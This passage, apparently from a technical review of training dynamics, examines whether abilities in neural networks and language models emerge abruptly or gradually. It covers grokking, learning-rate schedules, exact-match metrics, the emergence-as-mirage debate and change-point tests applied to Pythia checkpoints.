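The linear axis helps here because an S-curve against epochs rules out constant-rate learning, which would be steepest at the start. If the change really took 20 epochs, it was fast on both a linear and a log axis, since it took up 3% of the run and the epoch number grew by a factor of 1.09.

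The 20-epoch figure is hard to accept, though. The number of different correct words grows at an increasing rate over epochs 250 to 400, and the paper's captions describe epoch 300 as "approaching transition" and epoch 350 as inside the "transition band". These descriptions fit a change lasting from about epoch 230 to 400, which is over a quarter of the run and a 1.7-fold increase in epoch number. The paper does not give the spacing of its checkpoints, so readers can't tell how narrow a band it could have resolved. It also uses "epoch" and "step" for the same numbers, so the number of weight updates in the band is unclear.

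The agreement between measures is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because all the measures come from the same generated text and the same sorting of words into correct and incorrect. By default, the model always output its most likely next character, so a small shift in probabilities could change the text a lot. The study supports the conclusion that this one model got better at forming words mainly in the middle third of its run.

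### Grokking

Grokking is the best-known case where a log axis has shaped how people interpret a result. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets unseen examples right. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all divisions modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97) and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to become nearly perfect.

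On a log axis, this looks like a long plateau followed by a steep climb, but the climb takes up to 900,000 steps, nine-tenths of the run. Steady improvement from step 0 would have reached only 10% by step 100,000, so the reported figures are not far from a straight line. Power and colleagues also chose this run's settings to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Two other runs, both on addition modulo 113, were much quicker.

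| Run | Test performance improves | Length in steps | Factor of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | from about 100,000 to nearly 1,000,000 | up to 900,000 | about 10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | from about 9,400 to 14,000 | about 4,600 | 1.5 |
| *ExPLAIND* | between about 800 and 1,939 | at most about 1,100 | at most 2.4 |

The second row comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), and the third from *ExPLAIND* (2025). In both, the improvement is fairly fast when time is measured in doublings of the step count, but it still takes on the order of a thousand steps or more.

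Most definitions of grokking don't specify how quickly test accuracy must rise. Zhao requires that near-perfect test accuracy come much later than near-perfect training accuracy, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) defines grokking by when a network reaches its training and test targets. Both definitions would include a network whose test accuracy rose gradually throughout the delay.

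Longer delays may even come with slower learning. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted S-curves to training and test accuracy against epochs, and compared the steepness of the test curve with the length of the delay. Longer relative delays went with less steep rises in both of their settings, a solvable linear model and a small network that learned whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. A log axis partly hides this pattern because it compresses late training.

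The network also changes during the plateau. Nanda and colleagues found that their finished network adds numbers using sines and cosines at five frequencies. They removed those frequencies from the outputs of earlier checkpoints and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss rose from about step 1,400 to step 9,400, so the network was relying more and more on this algorithm while its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. They conclude that grokking comes from gradual strengthening "rather than being a sudden shift". Barez and colleagues explain that the measure is limited in practice because researchers derive it from the finished network and only then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

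There is some evidence for a phase transition in the stricter physical sense, but it occurs as the amount of training data changes, not over training time. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of examples used for training and the size of the arithmetic problem, with 50 seeds per setting. As the problem grew, a measure of concentration in the network's internal activity changed more sharply with the training share, at a share of roughly 0.4. This result concerns how much data the final network needs, so a run just above the threshold could still learn slowly.

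### Fast changes that come from the training schedule

Some fast changes happen because the people running the training changed a setting. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, usually rises linearly from near zero during warm-up. Warm-up typically takes 1–5% of pretraining, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In a run as long as Pythia's, it would last 1,430 to 7,150 steps and include the interval in which the models learned to copy.

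During warm-up, the sum of the learning rates so far grows with the square of the step number. If progress depends on that sum, a steady learner will look faster than it is. A constant-rate curve would span a factor of 4.7 in steps (the square root of 22) instead of 22, and could make 47% of its rise in one doubling of the step number instead of 25%.

Two papers support using the summed learning rate as a measure of training time. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) fits a law to at most three runs and uses it to predict loss under new schedules. The law has one term for the summed learning rate and another for reductions in the rate. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the same law and treats the sum as an effective time coordinate. Both papers deal with loss, so extending the idea to a single ability is an assumption.

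If it holds, it further weakens the case for abrupt learning in Pythia-1B. With a typical warm-up, the steady-learning prediction for step 64 falls from 53% to about 50%, which matches the reported score. A gain of 20 points in one doubling would also no longer rule out steady learning.

Loss can change more sharply near the end of a run. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and then falls. Loss is fairly flat in the stable phase and drops sharply once decay begins. *Through the River* (2025) explains this by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. A high learning rate keeps the weights bouncing between the valley's sides, and a lower one lets them settle towards the floor, so part of the drop reflects progress the model had already made. With the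 older cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually, improvement slows at the end, according to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026).

The size of the drop varies. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a training loss of 3.188 without decay and 3.125 with decay over 20% of the run, but 3.234 with decay over 10%. Decay over the last 10–20% of a run covers at most a third of a doubling, so if checkpoints are saved at each doubling, it usually falls between two consecutive checkpoints.

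Developers often change the training data when they start lowering the learning rate. *MiniLingua* (2025) trained a small model for European languages, lowering the learning rate to zero over the final 10% of training and switching to a mixture with 30% high-quality text. The paper attributes the sharp drop in loss to the new data. That is plausible, but the learning rate began to fall at the same point, and one run can't separate the two causes.

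To test whether a late jump in the main run came from the learning-rate schedule, researchers can start short extra runs from stable-phase checkpoints, lower the learning rate in each without changing the data, and score the results on one fixed test set. If the scores improve smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, the schedule caused the jump. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses this kind of branching to compare warm-up lengths.

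### Choosing an axis

The right axis depends on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable axis |
|---|---|
| An ability could appear between two tests a fixed number of steps apart | Step number |
| Most of the rise came within a stated factor of training | Logarithm of the step |
| Runs of very different lengths learned equally abruptly | Logarithm of the step |
| Learning sped up for some reason other than the learning rate | Summed learning rate |

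Checkpoint number is unsuitable as the time axis for all of these claims, because it makes the apparent speed of learning depend on when checkpoints were saved. Change-point methods that use checkpoint number as time have the same flaw. Plotting an ability against loss removes time, so it can't show how long a change took.

A log axis also needs a sensible starting point. Suppose developers continue training a model from step 100,000 on new data, and an ability develops from 100 to 1,100 steps after the switch. The rise spans a factor of 11 and looks gradual if steps are counted from the switch, but it spans a factor of 1.01 and looks like a jump if they are counted from the start of the original run. Both plots are accurate, so anyone who calls the rise gradual or abrupt has to state where the count begins.

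## How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

The metric plotted on a learning curve can be as misleading as the time axis. Gradual learning can look sudden if the metric gives no credit for partly right answers. Averaging over many skills can hide sudden improvements by making them look gradual.

### Exact match on a ten-token answer

Suppose a test asks for ten-token answers and scores them by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

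| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match score | Right answers expected out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 1.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 181 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 80 points.

The effect is large enough to make the check against constant-rate learning misleading. If per-token accuracy rises at a constant rate, the exact-match score goes from 10% to 90% while the number of steps grows by a factor of only 2.9, instead of 22, and it can gain 60 points in one doubling of steps, instead of 25. A large gain within a doubling therefore rules out constant-rate learning only for the quantity the metric measures. Per-token accuracy may still have risen at a constant rate.

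Mistakes are not independent, so p¹⁰ is only a guide to the exact-match score. At a per-token accuracy of 0.90, the exact-match score could be zero if every ten-token answer has one wrong token, or 0.90 if a tenth of the answers are wrong throughout and the rest are perfect. Measuring how much exact match has sharpened a particular curve requires scoring the same answers by both per-token accuracy and exact match.

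### The case that emergence is a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that metrics of this kind explain many reported emergent abilities. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as models grow:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants, with α negative. The probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−loss), and the probability of getting all K tokens right is p^K. For long answers, p^K stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, is roughly K(1 − p) and falls smoothly. This example varies model size, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one run.

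Schaeffer and colleagues' most direct test used GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to emerge suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. Only the metric had changed, so it must account for the difference.

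However, the experiment covered only four model sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the results don't show what happens between them. The smaller models were already partly right, which is strong evidence against an ability that appears from nothing, but weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout.

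They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities on these tasks, over 92% appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics, because widely used metrics would account for many of the reports even if the choice of metric had no effect.

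A broader count used an emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's results by the square root of the median squared change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics produced any candidates for emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the apparent jump at the end. The score also grows with the number of models tested. Ten models whose results rise in nine equal steps score 9, which is higher than the survey's example even though their results contain no jump.

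Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off made the same results look like a sudden ability. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it did so in any given language model. They say that language models may have genuine emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some of those reported.

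A steep rise in exact match can still matter to users. If an answer is useless unless every token is right, as with a password or a line of code, exact match measures what the user cares about, and usefulness does rise quickly. But by the mirage argument, we can't infer that the model's underlying skill rose equally quickly.

### Rare successes that a small test reads as zero

A small test can also make a plateau look flatter than it is. With 200 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.5%. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has an 82% chance of scoring zero on the 200-question test.

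A model that scores zero out of 200 could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. In the ten-token example, that rate corresponds to a per-token accuracy of 0.66. Per-token accuracy could therefore rise from near zero to about two-thirds while every checkpoint scores zero on a 200-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by generating more arithmetic questions. On the larger test, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^K predicts.

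Researchers can also measure how likely the model is to solve each question, even when it very rarely succeeds. Hu and colleagues developed one such method, PassUntil. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), it has effectively infinite resolution and lets researchers use small models to predict the chance of solving an individual question.

### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

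The best-known reply to the mirage argument compares abilities with pretraining loss, a model's loss on the general text it learns from. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints, spaced about 43 billion tokens apart, on twelve benchmarks. They also did 28 smaller or shorter training runs. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size.

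On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Du and colleagues then checked whether the plateau came from all-or-nothing scoring. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which also takes account of how the model spreads its probability over the wrong options. For one question it is

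Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − qⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the options, qⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The score for a test is the average over its questions, and lower is better.

With four options, a model that always gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5 if each option is right equally often. Neither model uses the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can come entirely from learning not to be overconfident. An average below 0.75 requires some information about which answer is right.

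The probability of the right option stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier but didn't drop below 0.75 until after the threshold. Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics don't remove the tipping point. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

Du and colleagues also question one of the mirage experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the Brier score improved smoothly on four BIG-Bench tasks where the multiple-choice accuracy of Google's LaMDA models rose suddenly. Du and colleagues infer that these Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on these tasks, and the smooth part of the curve mostly shows smaller models approaching the score a guesser would get. The smooth curve might still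 help someone predict when a larger model will beat guessing. That would support the mirage argument as Havlík reads it, as an argument about predictability.

Du and colleagues give good evidence that discontinuous scoring does not explain the plateaus on MMLU and C-Eval. They did not use the continuous metrics on the maths problems, so their results don't show the same there. Exact match could matter most on those problems, since a right final answer usually depends on several correct steps.

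Du and colleagues also describe scores that climb gradually after the threshold, which is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. They plot scores against loss, so the curve doesn't show how long the climb took, but the checkpoints were probably close enough together to reveal a jump. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter run that ended at 500 billion tokens scored close to chance, and in a longer run, checkpoints after that point are less than 9% apart.

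Slow progress during the plateau would also be hard to see in accuracy if it were smaller than the sampling error. Around 25% accuracy, two standard errors are about 0.7 points either way on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and about 2.4 points on C-Eval, which has 1,346.

The answer format may also hold a score at chance. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-1B had to answer with the letter of an option. It scored 25–26% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday common sense, but 42% on MMLU without worked examples. Du and colleagues regard HellaSwag as the easier test, so difficulty alone can't explain the low score. A plateau could therefore partly reflect that the model hasn't yet learned to answer in the required format. Du and colleagues' results on RACE, a reading test, count against this as the full explanation, because RACE uses a format similar to MMLU's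 and its scores rose from the start.

### The debate since 2024

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) later found loss thresholds in a much simpler setting, using small transformers of several sizes trained on a recall task. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but nearly all the models acquired each ability at about the same loss, 0.065 for one and a little over 0.1 for another. The smallest model acquired one ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. This supports the view that loss is a better predictor than model size of when an ability appears, but it doesn't show how quickly the ability then grows.

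*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* accepts the mirage argument and calls for continuous measures of what happens inside a model. But its word counts have the kind of threshold that the mirage argument is about, because the generated text changes only when a different character becomes the most likely.

By late 2026, the survey by Barez and colleagues had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal activity. According to the survey, how to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the underlying mechanism is still an unsolved problem.

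The induction-head results are hard to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring, because Olsson et al. and Howe both used differences in loss, which give partial credit. Even with partial credit, Howe found almost no copying in Pythia at step 512. The missing checkpoints, not the metric, make it uncertain how fast copying arose after that.

### Jumps that an average hides

Loss is continuous and gives partial credit, but the average loss over all text can hide sudden learning. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 1,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average loss then falls by only 0.004 nats, which is easy to miss even if the model learned the skill in a single step.

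Zhao describes a simple model in which each such skill is either learned or not, and the loss is the sum of the frequencies of the unlearned skills. If a few skills are common, a great many are rare, and the common ones are learned first, the loss can fall smoothly even though every skill is learned abruptly. Barez and colleagues conclude that a loss curve without bumps is no evidence that there were no transitions.

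Averages can also create a jump. Zhao considers a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose it has equal numbers of each, and accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on the easy questions while rising from 0% to 20% on the hard ones. The overall score stays at 30%. If accuracy then improves on both, the overall score appears to jump, although the model had been getting better at the hard questions all along.

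Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, looked for sudden learning under smooth loss curves. Their method, POLCA, splits changes in loss in two ways: by example, which here means a single token to predict, and by direction in parameter space. A direction is a particular combination of changes to the model's weights. The method has three stages:

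1. At regular points in training, it finds the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, excluding directions it has already chosen. It later discards directions along which the loss did not fall overall.
2. For every token and direction, it estimates how much of the change in that token's loss came from movement along that direction. The estimate is the slope of the token's loss along the direction times the distance that the weights moved, plus a correction for curvature.
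3. It adds up these changes over training, which gives one curve per token and direction. For each direction, it then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The main test used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions quite well but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% for POLCA.

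Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning one that started after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They found one in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups made from ordinary loss curves. With randomly chosen directions the share was 3.1%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of directions.

In a second test, they trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. The groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups changed suddenly along a single direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

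These results support the idea that a smooth loss can hide events that happen at different times. However, the 35.5% figure is the share of groups whose strongest acceleration comes late on average, not a count of jumps. The formula places a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most and sets no minimum size or speed, so every curve has one, however gradual it is.

A sudden change along one direction may not be a sudden change in ability, because the model's outputs depend on all directions together and movement along others can offset it. For the groups of Wikipedia tokens whose ordinary loss stayed smooth, POLCA found an abrupt change in one component of the loss, but a test of the model's predictions on those tokens would have shown gradual improvement.

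POLCA is also hard to apply to existing large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the Wikipedia model every 200 steps. They report measuring the arithmetic model every 20 steps, although their table of settings lists 5. They expect less frequent checkpoints to weaken the signal. On a doubling schedule, the weights can move so far between checkpoints that the slope at one is little help in predicting the loss at the next.

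### What survives a change of scale

A general rule separates the features of a curve that depend on the scale of the score from those that don't. Let y(t) be a score at training time t, and let g be a continuous, strictly increasing function that converts it to another scale. Then a small enough change in the old score makes only a small change in the new one, and a better score remains better.

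A conversion of this kind neither creates nor removes a discontinuity. If y is continuous at a given time, then g(y) is too, because g is continuous. The reverse also holds, because g has a continuous inverse.

Sharpness does not survive. If y rises continuously and strictly from 0 to 1, it has an inverse, and using that inverse as g turns the curve into a straight line. A second conversion can then bend the line into a near-step. The logistic curve gives a concrete case. If f is the share of the rise completed and u is the logarithm of the step, then

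ln(f/(1 − f)) = (u − u0)/s

A logistic curve becomes a straight line when plotted as log-odds, whether its transition width is 0.1 doublings or 6. The steepness of a fitted curve therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for the score.

The rule also separates two kinds of metric in the mirage argument. If tokens are correct independently of each other, exact match on ten tokens is p¹⁰, where p is per-token accuracy. This function is continuous and strictly increasing, so it can sharpen a rise but can't create a discontinuity. The grade on a single multiple-choice question can create one, because it switches from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others.

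A perfectly flat stretch also stays flat under rescaling, because equal scores remain equal. This makes a plateau at chance, like the one Du and colleagues found, harder to dismiss as an artifact of the metric than a steep rise. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a switch from accuracy to the Brier score, which uses information that accuracy discards. Two models that pick the same answers, one with 30% confidence and the other with 99%, have equal accuracy but different Brier scores.

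Sparse checkpoints make it useless to test for a discontinuity by converting the score to other continuous scales and checking whether the break remains, as the rule would in principle allow. Suppose four checkpoints score 2%, 3%, 96% and 97%. Some continuous, strictly increasing conversion turns these into the evenly spaced scores 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, whether the model took 500 steps to get from 3% to 96% or only one. Another conversion turns four evenly spaced scores into 2%, 3%, 96% and 97%. Rescaling can make any finite list of rising scores look smooth or abrupt, so it can't show what happened between the checkpoints.

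Closer checkpoints distinguish a continuous curve from one with a discontinuity. As the intervals shrink, the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints on a continuous curve shrinks towards zero on every continuous scale, whereas a discontinuity always leaves one interval with a rise of at least a fixed size. In a real run, checkpoints can't be less than one step apart, but that is close enough to tell a change that took 400 steps from one that took four.

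A metric with partial credit still helps when checkpoints are sparse, because more of them fall within the period when the score is rising. In the constant-rate example, exact match goes from 10% to 90% in about one and a half doublings of the step count, while per-token accuracy takes four and a half. If checkpoints are saved at each doubling, one or two fall within the rise in exact match, compared with four or five for per-token accuracy.

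### Reporting more than one score

A study that claims a jump should report a continuous score and the results for individual examples beside its headline metric. The continuous score could be token edit distance or the loss on the correct answer for written answers, and the right option's share of the probability given to all the options for multiple-choice questions. The loss on the right option alone can mislead, because it can fall while the wrong options also become more likely. Du and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study of BIG-Bench, in which the loss on right and wrong options fell together for most of training.

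Each score should also come with its chance level and the number of questions used. Zero correct answers out of 200 should be reported as "accuracy below about 1.5%" rather than as an absent ability. When a model has to answer by letter, testing a second format helps. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) does this for MMLU, using a version that replaces the lettered options with the text of the answer. It also tracks other benchmarks during training and finds fewer outliers in continuous scores than in discrete ones.

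Results for individual examples can explain a rise in average accuracy. Suppose accuracy goes from 30% to 60% between two checkpoints. In one model, the probability of the right answer may have risen slightly on nearly every question, enough to overtake the wrong answers on about a third of them. In another, it may have gone from almost zero to almost one on that third and stayed the same on the rest. Accuracy rises by the same amount in both models, but only the second changed a lot on individual questions.

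Researchers should choose all of these scores before they look at the curves. Schaeffer and colleagues warn about the number of possible combinations in BIG-Bench, which has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the total at about a million, although those figures multiply to only 88,000. Either number is large enough for some combinations to show a jump by chance. Someone studying a single run can also choose among tasks, metrics and subsets of checkpoints, and can find a smooth curve this way as easily as a sharp one. Researchers can remove most of that freedom by writing down in advance the metrics, the size of rise that will count as a jump, and the factor of increase in training within which it must occur. They can still add a metric later if they say they chose it after seeing the results.

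## Change-point tests and curve fits, and how they mislead

Researchers often support a claim of abrupt learning with a change-point method, which searches a series of scores for positions where the level, slope or distribution changed. Each method compares only the kinds of curve built into it, usually a flat line and a flat line with steps. Steps fit a smoothly rising score better than a flat line does, so the method can report abrupt changes even when learning was smooth.

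### What the methods assume

Flat segments suit some kinds of data. As *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains, replacing an instrument often shifts the average of a climate record. The average may be nearly constant before and after the replacement. A model in training has such a constant level only before it starts to learn a skill and after it has finished.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) methods look for one shift in the average. Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues (2023), in *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques*, give this version for n scores X₁ to Xₙ and a possible break after the k-th:

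CUSUM(k) = (X₁ + … + Xₖ − k × X̄)/(σ̂√n)

Here X̄ is the average of all the scores and σ̂ is their standard deviation. The estimated break is the k at which the statistic's absolute value is largest, and it counts as real if that value exceeds a threshold. For a 5% false-alarm rate the threshold is 1.358, assuming a long series with a constant average and independent noise.

The threshold has to account for the search over positions. A threshold of 0.98 would be enough if we knew in advance that any break would be in the middle, but applying it to the largest value anywhere in the series would find a break in pure noise about 29% of the time. Lund and colleagues report that climate researchers often use thresholds that ignore the search.

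PELT (pruned exact linear time) can find any number of breaks. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, designed it to minimise

total cost of all segments + β × number of breaks

For shifts in the average, each segment is usually scored by the squared error around its own average, divided by the noise variance. An extra break lowers the squared error or leaves it the same, so without the per-break penalty β, the method would add breaks everywhere. The common BIC penalty is p ln n, where p is the number of parameters a break adds. A shift in the average adds two, the new average and the position, so β = 2 ln n.

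PELT finds the best breaks for the first t points by building on the best breaks for shorter stretches. It discards positions that can no longer be optimal, which makes it fast on long series, such as DNA sequences, without changing the answer. With 19 checkpoints there are 262,144 possible sets of breaks, so a computer could try them all. The breaks PELT finds depend on the cost function and the penalty, so a paper that reports a PELT break should state both. PELT gives no p-value, so calling its break "significant" requires a separate test.

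If the analyst doesn't divide the squared errors by the noise variance, switching scores from fractions to percentages multiplies those errors by 10,000 while the penalty stays the same. A change-point test can then find no breaks in the fractions and many in the percentages.

Piecewise-linear fits, which forecasters also apply to trends across released models, allow the score to rise but assume a constant slope between bends. If a model learns at a constant rate, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap to its final score at each step, its score has no such bends but follows an S-curve on a log axis. The tangent at the steepest point of that curve meets the starting level at 0.18T and the final level at 2.7T, where T is the step at which the score has risen 63% of the way from start to finish. If T is 2,000, a fit with three straight pieces will put bends near steps 360 and 5,400,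 although the way the model learns doesn't change at either step.

Bayesian change-point models start with prior probabilities for the number and positions of breaks and update them using the scores. They show how uncertain a break's position is, but their probabilities compare only the curves the model includes. If all of those curves are flat between breaks, the model can give a break a probability close to 1 even when the scores rise smoothly.

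The prior also depends on the checkpoint schedule if every interval between checkpoints is treated as equally likely to contain the break. The first 1,000 steps then get 7% of the prior probability with all 154 Pythia checkpoints, but 61% with 19 checkpoints at roughly doubling steps. Lund and colleagues mention a better source of priors for climate data, records of when stations moved or changed instruments. The equivalent for a training run is the log of changes to the learning rate and the data.

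### Why a steady rise produces a break in the middle

Suppose a score rises by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, by R in total over n checkpoints, and measure R in standard deviations of the noise. If we split the series after a fraction x of the checkpoints, the average is about xR/2 before the split and (1 + x)R/2 after it. These averages differ by R/2 wherever we split. Fitting two averages instead of one therefore lowers the squared error by

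n × x(1 − x) × (R/2)²

This is largest at x = ½, where it equals nR²/16. With the BIC penalty, PELT adds a false break when nR²/16 is greater than 2 ln n, which means

R > √(32 ln n / n)

CUSUM has the same bias. Its value at the ramp's midpoint is R√n/(8σ̂), where σ̂² is about 1 + R²/12 because the rise adds to the variance of the scores.

| Checkpoints | Rise that gives a false PELT break | Rise that gives a false CUSUM break |
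|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2.2 noise standard deviations | 3.6 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 154 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Even a small, steady rise in accuracy can make PELT report a false break. If each checkpoint is tested on 200 new questions and gets about half right, the noise in its score has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. At that noise level, a steady rise of 8 points over 19 checkpoints is enough to produce a false break, and so is a rise of under 4 points over 154 checkpoints. More checkpoints make the problem worse because they give PELT more evidence that the average isn't constant.

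Larger rises produce several breaks. With 154 checkpoints and a steady rise of ten noise standard deviations, the best fit is a staircase of six flat segments. Lund and colleagues show the same effect in the area of Arctic sea ice each September from 1979 to 2021. A model with flat segments finds four breaks, but all four disappear when they add a straight-line trend to the model.

The false break appears in the middle of the list of checkpoints, which on a doubling schedule is very early in training. Noise can move the break, because a split 30% of the way along the list still gives 84% of the maximum improvement in fit.

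### A change point at step 256 in Pythia-410M

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) reports a change point in the exact middle of a list of 19 checkpoints. The index measures how suddenly information becomes readable from one layer of a model to the next. At each layer, Rahbar trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Rahbar then fitted a logistic curve to probe accuracy across the layers. The index is the steepness of that curve, β. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available throughout the brain all at once.

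Rahbar calculated the index for Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64,000, and at 143,000. PELT, run with the Python package ruptures and a minimum segment of three checkpoints, found a break at step 256. The average index was 39.57 before the break and 66.02 after, a rise of 67%. Step 256 is the middle of the 19 checkpoints, and a steady rise across them would produce a false break in the same place.

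However, the index peaked and then fell instead of rising steadily, so the ramp calculation can't by itself explain this break. According to Rahbar, the index was about 40 to 55 up to step 128, rose sharply at step 256, and peaked near 300 at step 1,000. From step 4,000 it settled at about 10 to 30, mostly below its early values, with a slight recovery at the end.

The average is higher after the break only because one checkpoint has a value near 300. Without that checkpoint, the average after the break is about 40, almost the same as before it. Rahbar says the high value is probably an artefact of fitting the curve to noisy data, since the training analysis used only 200 sentences per task. The untrained network at step 0 also scores higher than most checkpoints after step 4,000, so it is doubtful that the index tracks learning at this sample size.

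The break also fits poorly by squared error. Splitting the series at step 256 removes at most 6% of the squared error, because the peak is still far from the average on either side. If we estimate the noise from the data, the fit improves by about 1.1 units on the BIC scale, much less than the 5.9 needed to justify a break. A single downward break at step 4,000 would fit the described path better.

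Rahbar doesn't state the cost function or the penalty, so it is hard to tell why PELT placed a break at step 256. One possible reason is that the ruptures library tests only every fifth position by default. With 19 checkpoints, that leaves three possible breaks, after steps 8, 256 and 8,000. If Rahbar kept the default, PELT couldn't have placed a break at the start or end of the peak.

Before running the experiment, Rahbar predicted that the index would jump when induction heads form and then keep rising. The reported break came earlier, and the index later fell. Rahbar dates induction heads to about step 2,000 and infers that the break preceded them by nearly a factor of ten. Howe's results put copying in Pythia between steps 512 and 1,000, which reduces the factor to between two and four, a gap of one to two checkpoints.

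Rahbar ran the same analysis on Pythia-1.4B and reports that PELT found no break, although that model's index swung even more widely. The index jumped to about 135 at step 8 and collapsed, then ranged from 100 to 291 between steps 128 and 1,000, and was close to zero from step 4,000. Rahbar again attributes the extreme values to curve fitting. The null result weakens the case for a general transition at step 256. Pythia-410M may still have changed temporarily between steps 256 and 2,000, but checking that would require more sentences and other seeds.

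### Change points for 67 kinds of grammar

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) uses change points to date when a language model learned grammar. Manna and colleagues trained a small model on 100 million words with one seed and tested it on 67 categories of sentence pairs, where one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. They found, without relying on change points, that in 24 categories the model on average preferred the ungrammatical sentences early in training, and in nearly all of these it still did at the end.

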